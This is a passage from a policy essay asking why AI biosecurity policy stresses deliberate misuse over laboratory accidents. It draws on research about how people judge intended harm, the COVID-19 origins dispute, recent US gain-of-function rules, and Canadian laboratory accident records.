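Another meeting, in Washington in June 2025, brought together more than 50 people from universities, industry and government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that they discussed accidental releases but emphasized deliberate misuse. Three people wrote the background papers, and they worked on AI and national security, AI policy and global risk. One of them, Yong-Bee Lim, had previously written about biosafety with Gillum, so people in the two professions do sometimes work together. But the resulting policy options covered tests of AI uplift,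 DNA screening, controlled access to models and better government coordination, and none concerned laboratory safety practices.

Biosafety officers also have trouble influencing the security policies they carry out. In October 2024, Gillum, Knight and Vogel gathered 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss a new federal policy on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens (*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, 2025). Participants supported the policy's goals but found its terms so unclear that institutions might apply it quite differently. Because the policy applied only to federally funded work, they also worried that research would move to places it did not cover. President Trump rescinded the policy in May 2025, before institutions had to follow it. Gillum had argued two years earlier that biosafety officers should sit on the committees that write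 such rules, not just send in comments.

If biosafety officers struggle to influence a federal policy they have to apply, AI companies could easily overlook them too. The companies may not know many officers, who mostly work at universities and often have other duties. A company could fix that fairly easily by approaching ABSA International or hiring an experienced officer. But Anthropic's work with Gryphon Scientific on misuse suggests that contact alone might not change much.

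## The argument that people judge intended harm as worse

Legislators and AI company staff might concentrate on attackers even without advice from bioterrorism specialists, because people generally react more strongly to harm that somebody meant to cause. In a review of research on moral judgement, the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman (2015) calls this one of the oldest and most reliable findings in the field. He quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog knows the difference between being kicked and being stumbled over.

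People may believe that a deliberate outbreak does more damage than an accidental one with the same death toll. That would be a factual mistake, even if the deliberate outbreak is morally worse, just as a kick can be morally worse than a stumble without leaving a bigger bruise. If people make this mistake, governments may spend too much on preventing attacks.

### Ames and Fiske's experiments

In a series of studies published in 2013 as *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Princeton University psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested whether people overestimate harm that is intended. In one study, 80 people read that a chief executive's poor investment had cost employees at a profit-sharing company part of their pay. Some read that the investment was a mistake, and others read that the executive had deliberately chosen a bad investment so that employees would work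 harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but people who read the second rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

That result is open to interpretation, because a deliberate pay cut might really hurt employees more by destroying their trust in the company. Ames and Fiske therefore also used a task with a correct answer. They told 55 people about a town with a severe water shortage and showed them the resulting losses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* explains that figures such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops appeared in quick succession on a screen, and participants then estimated the total.

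The losses came to $2,862. People who thought nobody had intended the shortage estimated them at $2,753 on average, about 4% too low. People who read that a man had deliberately diverted the river estimated them at $5,120 on average, about 79% too high.

Accounts of this experiment differ on what the first group read. Scientific American describes an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science and a blog post, *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), describe a natural drought. If it was a drought, the experiment compared sabotage with a natural event rather than with human carelessness. The experiment on the chief executive doesn't have this problem, because the same person caused the loss in both versions.

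Ames and Fiske checked whether participants were being careless or using the total to express disapproval. Participants still overestimated the total when they were offered money for accuracy. They also overestimated it when they could enter punitive damages separately from the sum of the listed losses, which let them punish the man without changing the sum.

Ames and Fiske's explanation is that people exaggerate harm to build a case against whoever caused it. In some of the studies they measured "blame motivation", the combined wish to blame, condemn and punish. Once they allowed for differences in blame motivation, intent made no further difference to how much harm people saw. This does not prove that the wish to blame came first, since someone who already sees more harm may also want to blame more. They also could not run this analysis for the drought, because nobody was to blame for the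 lack of rain.

A follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (Ames and Fiske, 2015), measured the wish to blame through behaviour. Participants who read about intended harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks, and a further experiment measured how hard and how long people worked at it. This is good evidence that intent makes people want to blame, but less direct evidence that wanting to blame makes them miscount the harm.

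### Later studies, including one of judges

No other team appears to have published an attempt to repeat the adding-up task exactly, but studies using other methods have found something similar. In one that Scientific American describes, researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania asked people about a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose nurse had cut off her food supply. People who thought the nurse had done it intentionally credited the patient with more mental capacity than people who thought it was unintentional. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports that both Black and White participants saw more harm in an act of cultural appropriation when they believed the person had bad intentions.

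*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020) is the most useful of these studies for policy because it tested professionals. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues gave short stories about one person harming another to 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without law degrees. The accidental and intentional stories covered an equivalent range of harms, but all three groups rated the intended harms as more severe on a scale from 1 to 9.

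Baez and colleagues conclude that legal expertise can weaken some biases. Gruesome descriptions affected the moral judgements of people without law degrees but not those of judges or attorneys. However, their results suggest that the professionals had a wider gap between their ratings of intended and accidental harm. Judges and attorneys rated intended harm about as severely as everyone else did but rated accidental harm as less severe. They may have been answering a slightly different question, since "how harmful was the action" leaves more room for moral judgement than a sum of money does. Even so, the study gives no reason to assume that professional experience stops people from discounting accidents.

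### Dread and probability neglect

Research on fear also supports this conclusion. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, studied why people worry about some hazards far more than the number of deaths would suggest, and attributed this partly to dread. Jagiello and Hills, in *Bad News Has Wings*, describe dread risks as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic, and give terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents as examples. Slovic argued that people mean more by "risk" than the expected number of deaths, so he did not regard these reactions as simple ignorance.

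Nuclear accidents inspire dread, so dread alone cannot explain why AI policy contains so little about laboratory accidents. A virus that escaped from a laboratory would also be hard to control and possibly fatal, and its victims would never have agreed to the risk. Dread better explains why AI companies worry more about pandemics than about ordinary injuries.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named a related tendency probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. In Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009), the risk researcher William Burns applied the idea to terrorism, writing that vivid images of an attack lead people to overreact to very small probabilities. This could matter a great deal for biological attacks. In the invented example given earlier, whether attacks or accidents caused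 more expected deaths depended on an attack's chance of success. Someone who thought only about the 100 million possible deaths would ignore that chance.

People still seem to give probability some weight. Rosoff and John (2009), in *Risk Perception*, surveyed a national sample of 1,000 Americans online about terrorism and other dangers. For both kinds of danger, people's sense of risk was more closely related to how likely they thought an event was than to how many people they thought it would kill. Respondents may have been calmer, though, than people who have just watched an attack on the news.

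Fear also responds poorly to the size of a disaster, whether or not anyone intended it. In experiments reported in *The Risks We Dread*, people imagined a danger that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated their fear from 0 to 10. For an unknown disease, fear rose by 1.4 points between 10 and 100 deaths but hardly changed between 100 and 1,000. The pattern was the same for poisonous fumes released in a factory accident and for an earthquake. Public fear may therefore be a poor guide to the most extreme disasters, where the difference between thousands and millions of deaths matters most.

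### Experiments that compare attacks with accidents

Burns and Slovic asked 121 business students in California to imagine incidents at a theme park. Each student read 16 scenarios, which varied in factors such as whether terrorists were responsible, whether the danger was an explosion or an infectious disease, and whether there were 0, 15 or 495 casualties. According to *Predicting and Modelling Public Response to a Terrorist Strike*, terrorism and the type of danger influenced the students' reactions most, and the number of casualties made little difference once the other factors were taken into account.

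The design probably exaggerated that contrast. Each student could compare terrorist with non-terrorist incidents, having read about both, but saw only one casualty figure. A student who read only about incidents with 15 casualties had no reason to think of 15 as small. The survey also compared terrorism with a mixture of accidents and ordinary crimes, so its main result is about terrorism more than about intent.

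Burns and Slovic (2008), in *The Diffusion of Fear*, then used the survey to build a computer model of a city with a million adults. They simulated three incidents that each killed 500 people. Each incident had a "risk signal" between 0 and 1, representing features of the event that warn of immediate or future danger.

| Simulated incident | Risk signal | Length of investigation | Share of adults fearful after two months |
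|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attack | 1.0 | 60 days | 44% |
| Bomb attack | 0.8 | 30 days | 24% |
| Accidental propane explosion | 0.3 | 10 days | 20% |

Burns and Slovic built much of the difference into the model, though people sometimes take such figures as a measurement of how much more the public fears attacks. They chose the risk signals from the survey and from conversations with emergency workers, and used their own judgment to set how long each investigation would last. In the equation for how fast an investigation grows, they gave the risk signal a weight of 85% and casualties a weight of 10%. The simulation also has no accidental release of anthrax, which would be the natural comparison for a laboratory leak. After two months the two explosions differ by only four percentage points and the two attacks by twenty, so by then the germ and the long investigation matter more than whether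 terrorists caused the event.

A later survey has a similar problem. *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, by Burns, compared reactions to a dirty bomb (a conventional bomb mixed with radioactive material) that killed 180 people and an earthquake that killed 195. The bomb caused much more concern and made people much less willing to visit the city or do business with it. But radiation frightens people even when it is released by accident, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference came from intent.

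The closest comparison of an attack with a laboratory accident gave a different result. In *Flu, Risks, and Videotape*, Rosoff, John and Prager (2012) showed 600 people in the Washington and Los Angeles areas simulated local news reports covering 15 days of a worsening flu epidemic. The reports attributed the virus to terrorists, an accident in a medical laboratory or an unknown source, depending on the version. As the epidemic grew, people saw the most risk, and were most likely to avoid normal activities, when the source was unknown. In their summary of the results, the researchers report no difference between the terrorist attack and the laboratory accident.

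This study deserves more weight than the others here because it changed only the disease's origin. It suggests that during an epidemic, people care more about whether anyone understands what is happening than about whether someone intended it. It did not measure how much they think the government should spend on preventing each kind of release, and intent might matter more to that judgment.

An experiment on nuclear power also suggests that intent is only one of several influences. Cui, Rosoff and John (2018), in *Public Response to a Near-Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario*, told 773 people about a near miss at a reactor that began with a software failure, a cyberterrorist attack or an earthquake. Causes from outside the plant alarmed people more than causes from inside it, and the earthquake, which involved no intent, caused more alarm than the software failure.

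### Why extra weight on intent can be reasonable

It can be reasonable to react more strongly to an attack than to an equally deadly accident, because intent is useful evidence about what a person will do next. *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people rely heavily on intentions and desires when they judge character, and argues that this fits the purpose of predicting behaviour. For example, people think worse of a chief executive who asks for a marble table engraved with their own likeness than of one who asks for a cash bonus, although they consider neither request wrong. Similarly, people who learn that a poisoning was deliberate also learn that the poisoner may try again, perhaps with a better method. Accidents are also evidence of future danger, since a laboratory that has leaked once may still have the same faulty air filter and the same managers.

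Deterrence is another reason to treat intended harm as worse. Punishment cannot prevent a drought, but the prospect of prison may discourage an attacker, so a society that reacts strongly to deliberate harm may prevent more of it. This is a better reason to treat people differently from nature than to treat attackers differently from careless laboratories. A laboratory director can also respond to the prospect of fines and lawsuits, and may be easier to deter than a terrorist who expects to die.

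A society may also value protection from wrongdoing for its own sake, beyond the number of lives saved. Criminal law already treats murder as worse than negligent killing, although both cause a death. When Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) wrote *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, economists' best estimates of the value of preventing one expected death averaged about $6.5 million, and many came from studies of workplace risks. Robinson and colleagues thought the figure for terrorism might be up to twice as high, because people may find it more dreaded, more ambiguous and less controllable.

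Doubling the value of preventing each death from an attack would change biosecurity policy less than it might seem. In the earlier example, attacks would then matter as much as accidents if their chance of success were about 0.11%, rather than 0.22%. That justifies spending somewhat more on preventing attacks but is a poor reason to ignore accidents. Some of the extra value would also apply to deaths from accidents, because people who live near a laboratory cannot control what happens inside it.

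Attacks may also do more economic damage because people fear them. In Burns's economic model of Los Angeles, which used the dirty-bomb survey, changes in behaviour such as lower spending reduced output by about 15 times as much as deaths, injuries and interrupted business did. Officials have good reason to count those losses, even if they think the public is overreacting.

These arguments explain some of the experiments much better than others. They work well for the theme park and the dirty bomb, where the questions were about future risk and what people would do next. A family that stays away from a park after a bombing, but not after a gas explosion, may expect another bomb. The arguments also fit the flu experiment, since people who don't know where a virus came from can't tell whether the release is over. They partly explain the result for the chief executive, who might cut pay again.

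They do not explain the adding-up task, because the losses on the list came to $2,862 whatever the man might do to the river the following year. Participants who had missed some of the figures may have guessed that a saboteur would do more damage than dry weather. That guess would be sensible in ordinary life, but it was wrong about this list. The ratings by judges and attorneys are harder to classify, because the harms were equivalent but the question was less exact.

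### Whether the effect reaches policymakers

Ames and Fiske suggest that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks when problems such as malnutrition might deserve more of the money, and that one possible reason is that people exaggerate intended harm. Their experiments did not test policymakers, and no published study seems to have tested whether legislators or AI companies' safety staff exaggerate it too. The nearest evidence comes from the judges and attorneys, but they rated harm that an identified person had already done, whereas safety staff have to estimate the probability and size of harm that nobody has yet caused.

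The companies' thresholds also leave limited room for this error, because a threshold of thousands of deaths is the same whoever causes them. Intent could still influence staff's earlier choice of which scenarios to consider. The experiments with fixed lists of losses do not show whether it does.

Policymakers might instead be responding to public fear. Recent polls provide little evidence on whether people fear attacks more than accidents, because their questions cover attacks or AI in general, with no laboratory accident for comparison. In a Morning Consult poll of more than 2,000 American voters, 76% thought it likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States, according to MacKenzie's *Poll*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Lucas (2026), in *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared*, reports an April poll by another advocacy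 group, Defend Forgotten America, in which terrorism was the leading national security concern and only 9% thought the country extremely prepared for a biological threat. By contrast, 10,000 people surveyed in five countries by a group called Seismic expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, so they do not seem to be demanding protection from AI-enabled bioweapons.

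Officials may also drive public fear instead of responding to it. The political scientist John Mueller argued in Cato Unbound (2009) that American officials appeared to think the public was not worried enough about terrorism. He cited a 2002 Department of Homeland Security document warning that terrorists could strike "at any place, at any time, and with virtually any weapon". His argument fits the history of bioterrorism policy in the 1990s.

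Burns and Slovic observe that the anthrax letters, which killed five people, led to a huge effort in research, preparedness and stockpiling. This doesn't clearly show that policy responds to intent more than to deaths, because the letters arrived just after the attacks of September 2001, and for years investigators could not say who had sent them or whether more would follow. The strong response could have come from an exaggerated sense of harm, a reasonable fear of another attack, or both.

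An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give legislative aides and company safety staff a forecast of an outbreak with the same probability and death toll, but tell half of them that it would begin with an attack and half that it would begin with a laboratory leak. They could then ask how much each would spend to prevent it. The forecast would have to rule out further releases, since otherwise spending more to stop the attacker might be sensible.

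## The argument that the COVID-19 origins dispute made scientists reluctant to discuss laboratory accidents

Scientists may have found laboratory accidents awkward to discuss since 2020, when people began to argue over whether one had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, China, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. Some people think the virus escaped from that institute, and others think it passed to humans from wild animals, probably at a market. The question soon divided Americans by party.

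According to this argument, a biologist who warned about any kind of accident risked seeming to take a side in the origins dispute, and might lose colleagues or funding, or receive threats. Warning about terrorists carried no such risk, so when AI companies and officials began asking for advice on biology, around 2023, experts would have found misuse easier to discuss. There is some evidence that scientists avoided the origins question, but very little that their reluctance affected AI policy.

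### How a laboratory origin became a partisan claim

On 1 February 2020 Anthony Fauci, who then ran the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, joined a conference call with leading virologists. Some suspected that someone had altered the virus in a laboratory. Fauci wrote in his notes that "there was not total agreement", according to Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* (2026). On 19 February, 27 scientists published a statement in The Lancet that condemned suggestions of an unnatural origin as "conspiracy theories". In March several scientists from the early discussions published the "Proximal Origin" paper, writing that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Their defenders say they changed their minds as they analysed the virus, while Senator Rand Paul and other critics accuse them of a cover-up.

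President Trump said in April 2020 that he had seen evidence for a laboratory origin. Facebook and YouTube removed posts that promoted the idea. Discussion was difficult partly because people used "laboratory origin" to mean several different things. *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy* (2021) reports that discussion in 2020 was mostly about a deliberately engineered virus, and that scientists became more open to the possibility of an accident once people separated the two ideas. In May 2021 a group that included the virologist Jesse Bloom wrote in Science that accidental release and natural spillover "both remain viable", and called for a proper investigation of each.

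Many virologists thought the origins dispute was harming their field. In *Virology under the Microscope*, Goodrum and colleagues (2023) called both a laboratory origin and an animal origin plausible, but judged the animal origin better supported and urged people to limit speculation. They complained that a "small but vocal group" was conflating legitimate questions about safe research with uncertainty about COVID-19. Bahry (2023) replied in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* that leading scientists had damaged public trust by dismissing a laboratory leak too early. In *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024), 41 scientists warned that an "anti-science movement" growing out of the lab leak theory was endangering researchers and preparation for the next pandemic.

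The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that the matter would remain inconclusive without more data, as Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports. *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* (Anderson, 2026) sets out the main evidence on each side. The earliest known cases cluster around a market that sold live wild animals, and researchers found the virus and genetic traces of susceptible species in the same corner of it. But nobody has found an infected animal there. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had also joined a rejected 2018 grant proposal to insert a feature into coronaviruses similar to one that distinguishes the pandemic virus from its close relatives. China has withheld data that might settle the question.

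American politicians have meanwhile become more divided. The CIA leans towards a laboratory origin with low confidence and the FBI with moderate confidence, while the Trump administration treats it as established. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released documents that she said showed Fauci influencing the agencies' assessments (IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026)). In July Fauci declined more than 100 times to answer a Senate committee's questions. A week later the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt.

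### What scientists report about speaking out

Scientists on both sides say they suffered for their views. Nikolai Petrovsky, an Australian vaccine researcher, was considering a laboratory origin when the Lancet statement appeared. In Undark's *Lab Leak* (2021), he said the statement infuriated him because conspiracy theorists were "the last thing we were". In *What a COVID-19 Food Fight Says About Scientific Discourse*, Pielke writes that several prominent virologists blocked him on Twitter soon after he called for an independent investigation. He also describes a letter in which advocates of an animal origin asked Rutgers University to sanction two of its scientists, Biosafety Now co-founders Richard Ebright and Bryce Nickels, for their comments on Twitter.

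In an article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, a researcher who thinks the virus came from animals described email hacking and abuse so bad that he considered leaving his field. He asked for anonymity because he feared more of the same. Scientific American's *Divisive COVID ‘Lab Leak’ Debate Prompts Dire Warnings from Researchers* reported in 2021 that some people also feared the rhetoric would feed anti-Asian harassment and offend Chinese researchers whose cooperation the investigation needed. Those concerns would have given scientists a reason to stay out of the argument even if they weren't afraid for themselves.

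Surveys confirm that abuse was common. In 2021, Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19. *Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse* reports that more than two-thirds described bad experiences after interviews or posts, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15% had received death threats. In a 2022 survey of 359 American doctors, biomedical scientists and trainees, 64% reported harassment over their pandemic comments. A survey of American doctors before the pandemic had found 23%, but the two figures are hard to compare. *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that the 2022 survey recruited through Twitter, where people who had suffered abuse were easy to find and had a reason to answer.

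These surveys covered comments on every aspect of the pandemic, including vaccines and masks, so they cannot show how much of the abuse concerned the virus's origin, nor do they show that anyone stopped speaking out. But in an interview study, *Public backlash against science communicators*, everyone interviewed either knew of scientists who had censored themselves or assumed that some had. A few described colleagues who had abandoned a contested subject, but more often people turned down certain interviews or left a platform, and several later came back. Some interviewees thought the scientists the public hears most are those most willing to put up with hostility. Ebright and Nickels fit that description, since both were still campaigning in 2026. The study was about contested science in general, though, and someone who avoids television interviews may still speak frankly to an AI company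 in private.

### Silence and sincere disagreement

Scientists may say little about laboratory accidents because they think accidents are a small part of the danger. Fauci's notes contain a version of this view, that "just because two alternatives are possible that does not mean that they are equally ...". Showing reluctance would require evidence that scientists' private opinions differed from their public statements. The Proximal Origin paper is the best-known candidate, because its authors had privately taken a laboratory origin seriously only weeks earlier. But people do change their minds about a new virus within weeks, so the paper could reflect either reluctance or a sincere change of opinion.

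Expert surveys are another way to compare private and public views. In a 2024 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, 168 experts in subjects such as virology and epidemiology put the chance of an animal origin at 77% on average and of a research accident at 21%. About a fifth thought an animal origin was no more likely than the alternatives combined. These experts took an accident much more seriously than the flat dismissals of early 2020 did, although some may have changed their views because of later evidence. The results suggest that most experts who favour an animal origin do so sincerely, and that many still consider an accident a real possibility.

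Sincere disagreement about the origin of COVID-19 can lead to very different estimates of how dangerous laboratories are. Anderson puts the pandemic's death toll at about 25 million. Someone who thinks there is a 21% chance that a laboratory accident caused the pandemic would attribute about 5 million expected deaths to accidents, while someone who thinks the chance is 1% would attribute 250,000. The second person could reasonably spend less time on accidents without fearing anyone's reaction. *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses*, a 2023 editorial, states that neither explanation is readily falsifiable with the information available, so this disagreement may last.

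People can support safer laboratories without taking a side on the origin of COVID-19. Bloom told NPR that scientists should reduce the risk of both research-related and natural outbreaks while they keep investigating. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya leans towards a laboratory origin but reached much the same conclusion, saying "we probably should just do both" at a lecture reported in the Washington Examiner's *NIH hosts lecture making the case*.

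The virologists' 2023 commentary is harder to classify. Goodrum and colleagues accepted that questions about laboratory safety were legitimate, but criticised a USA Today article on where the next pandemic might start because they thought it gave too much weight to man-made threats. Their objection therefore applied to human-caused risks in general, including accidents, and not only to COVID-19. It may have been fair, since animal viruses have often caused epidemics, but it may also have reflected a fear, older than the pandemic, that talk of accidents would bring restrictions on their own research.

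### The gain-of-function dispute before 2020

Scientists had already argued openly about laboratory accidents for years. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board at first asked the journals to leave out the methods, mainly because it feared someone could copy them to cause harm. The board later dropped its objection, and the journals published both papers in 2012.

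By 2014 the argument focused more on accidents. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a flu sample with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox at NIH. More than 300 scientists signed a statement calling for a pause in experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens, and in October the government stopped funding some gain-of-function research. It commissioned Gryphon Scientific's study of accidents and misuse during the funding pause, which ended in 2017.

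These events count against the argument in one respect. American policy had concentrated on bioterrorism since the 1990s, so a dispute that began in 2020 can't have created the focus on misuse. But they also show that hundreds of scientists once signed a warning about accidents, even though colleagues stood to lose grants. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity specialist, told a Senate committee that this was "not a new policy debate, but COVID-19 reignited it" (Parker (2024)). Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes the debate since then as more public and more bitter. So a weaker version of the argument could still be true, in which the dispute kept accidents out of AI policy when companies and governments were first writing it.

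### The May 2025 executive order

The dispute also made laboratory accidents a higher political priority. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research. It described such research in places without adequate safeguards as reckless and said that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices". *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a White House fact sheet, promised protection from "lab accidents and other biosecurity incidents" and named COVID-19 and the 1977 Russian flu as likely examples.

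The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could have significant consequences for society and that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist a vaccine. Institutions that broke the rules could lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. Trump signed the order one day before the Biden administration's 2024 policy on such research was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials then missed most of the deadlines it set.

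| What the order required | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research | Immediate guidance | NIH stopped considering new grants for it within two days and began pausing existing projects in summer 2025 |
| Revise or replace the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA | 3 August 2025 | Officials missed the deadline |
| Replace the 2024 research policy | 2 September 2025 | The White House approved a new policy on 20 July 2026 |
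| Produce a strategy for research without federal funding, and propose any new laws it needs | 1 November 2025 | The July 2026 policy left the subject to a working group |

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists to state in writing whether a proposed project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. The government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might become dangerous, the scientist and an institutional committee assess its risks and benefits, and a single national review body then advises the funding agency. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists reported no danger. A scientist who unexpectedly creates something dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours.

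The policy is not yet fully in force. It gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance in one passage (mid-November 2026) and 180 days in another (mid-January 2027). Existing suspensions last until the guidance and the review body are in place. They cover 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics question why tuberculosis is on the list, since it spreads slowly and is treatable.

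Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks officials meant to "put a chill on" infectious-disease research in general (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). If pathogen researchers now expect any discussion of accidents to end in bans, they have more reason to avoid the subject than they did in 2023.

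### Why the attention did not reach AI policy

The 2025 order does not mention AI, and the 2026 policy mentions it only briefly. If a laboratory plans to build a dangerous organism designed with AI, the policy applies as it would to any other organism. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including designing new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns is involved. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group to "monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the warnings about attackers in the AI Action Plan and in the AI executives' letter on synthetic DNA.

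The Action Plan is strong evidence against the argument, at least for the federal government. The administration published it less than three months after the order on laboratory research, and the same White House science office worked on both. These officials had just blamed a laboratory accident for the worst pandemic in a century, so they were not reluctant to discuss accidents, but they still wrote about attackers rather than accidents when they addressed AI.

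More likely, the Trump administration saw accidents as a problem with particular experiments, funded by particular agencies and sometimes carried out in China. The remedy was to change the conditions on research grants. AI companies mostly don't depend on those grants, and the administration wanted them to move faster. Its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, aims to speed up science with AI and includes biotechnology among its priorities. A rule that treated AI as a cause of accidents would have slowed a technology the administration was promoting.

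The dispute may have had more influence on people outside government. One organiser of the DNA letter praised screening as bipartisan and noncontroversial, a description that did not fit rules on laboratory accidents by 2026. A company that wanted support from both parties had a reason to ask for protection against terrorists, even if its staff worried equally about accidents. However, there is no public record of a company or an adviser reasoning this way.

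Ashish Jha's case suggests that people can overcome any reluctance to discuss laboratory accidents and still concentrate on misuse. Jha coordinated the Biden White House's response to COVID-19, and in 2026 he told CNN that he had come to think a laboratory leak more likely than an animal origin. He also contributed to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on AI and biology published that August. The report includes a section on laboratory regulation, but the main warning in its summary is that AI and cheaper biotechnology will "lower barriers to entry and misuse". Jha's contribution was about detecting outbreaks, which matters however they begin.

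## The argument that AI makes laboratory accidents a larger concern

Some researchers think AI policy concentrates so heavily on misuse that it neglects a growing danger of laboratory accidents. The fullest statement of this view is *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which gives three reasons for paying more attention to biosafety. Laboratories keep having accidents, both in legitimate research and in illicit weapons programmes. AI is making more people capable of advanced biology and will probably speed up their work, which could raise the total number of accidents. AI may also spread the work to poorly funded laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers without safety staff. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) gives a similar warning, calling accidental releases "already a serious vulnerability".

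GovAI describes accidents as frequent but usually less harmful, and some forms of misuse as rarer but often more severe. It calls biosafety "the foundation of a layered defense" and says governments would still need separate measures against the most catastrophic attacks. Someone who thinks attacks account for most expected deaths could therefore accept nearly everything GovAI proposes.

Some safety measures also make misuse harder. GovAI points out that training, containment and the reporting of near misses help expose work done outside required procedures. An inspector checking the air filters may notice an unapproved project.

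### What the accident records show

Canada has unusually good records because its law requires licensed laboratories to report incidents to the federal government. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures to a pathogen or toxin, or about 52 a year. Confirmed exposures rose to 63 in 2023 (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*) and 71 in 2024 (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*). Laboratories may have had more accidents or become better at reporting them, and the figures are not evidence that AI contributed.

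Most of these accidents did little harm, which is the most obvious objection to GovAI's argument. In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) found that 96.6% of the 1,058 people involved in exposures between 2016 and 2024 did not become infected, which leaves about 36 who did. In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) reported that six of nine incidents that led to infections involved salmonella or *E. coli*. American figures are similar. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven described infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person.

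A few accidents involve far more dangerous organisms. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, lists six cases in which the SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, four of them from the same Chinese laboratory. The review also cites a worldwide survey that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal.

That survey almost certainly missed most laboratory infections. It found about 14 incidents a year worldwide, while Canada alone recorded about four infected people a year. Canada has roughly half a percent of the world's population, so it is unlikely to have more than a quarter of the world's laboratory infections. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that no such list is complete because compilers depend on laboratories to report their own mistakes, much of the literature covers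 hospital and clinical work, and old accidents keep coming to light. Severe accidents can stay hidden too. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on contaminated meat for more than a decade.

The records support GovAI's description of laboratory accidents as persistent, but its description of them as "well-documented" is true of only a few countries. The records also can't show how likely a very large accident is, because a country could have thousands of harmless exposures before one that started an epidemic.

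### How accidents can rise while laboratories become safer

GovAI's argument about the growth of biological work depends on a simple multiplication:

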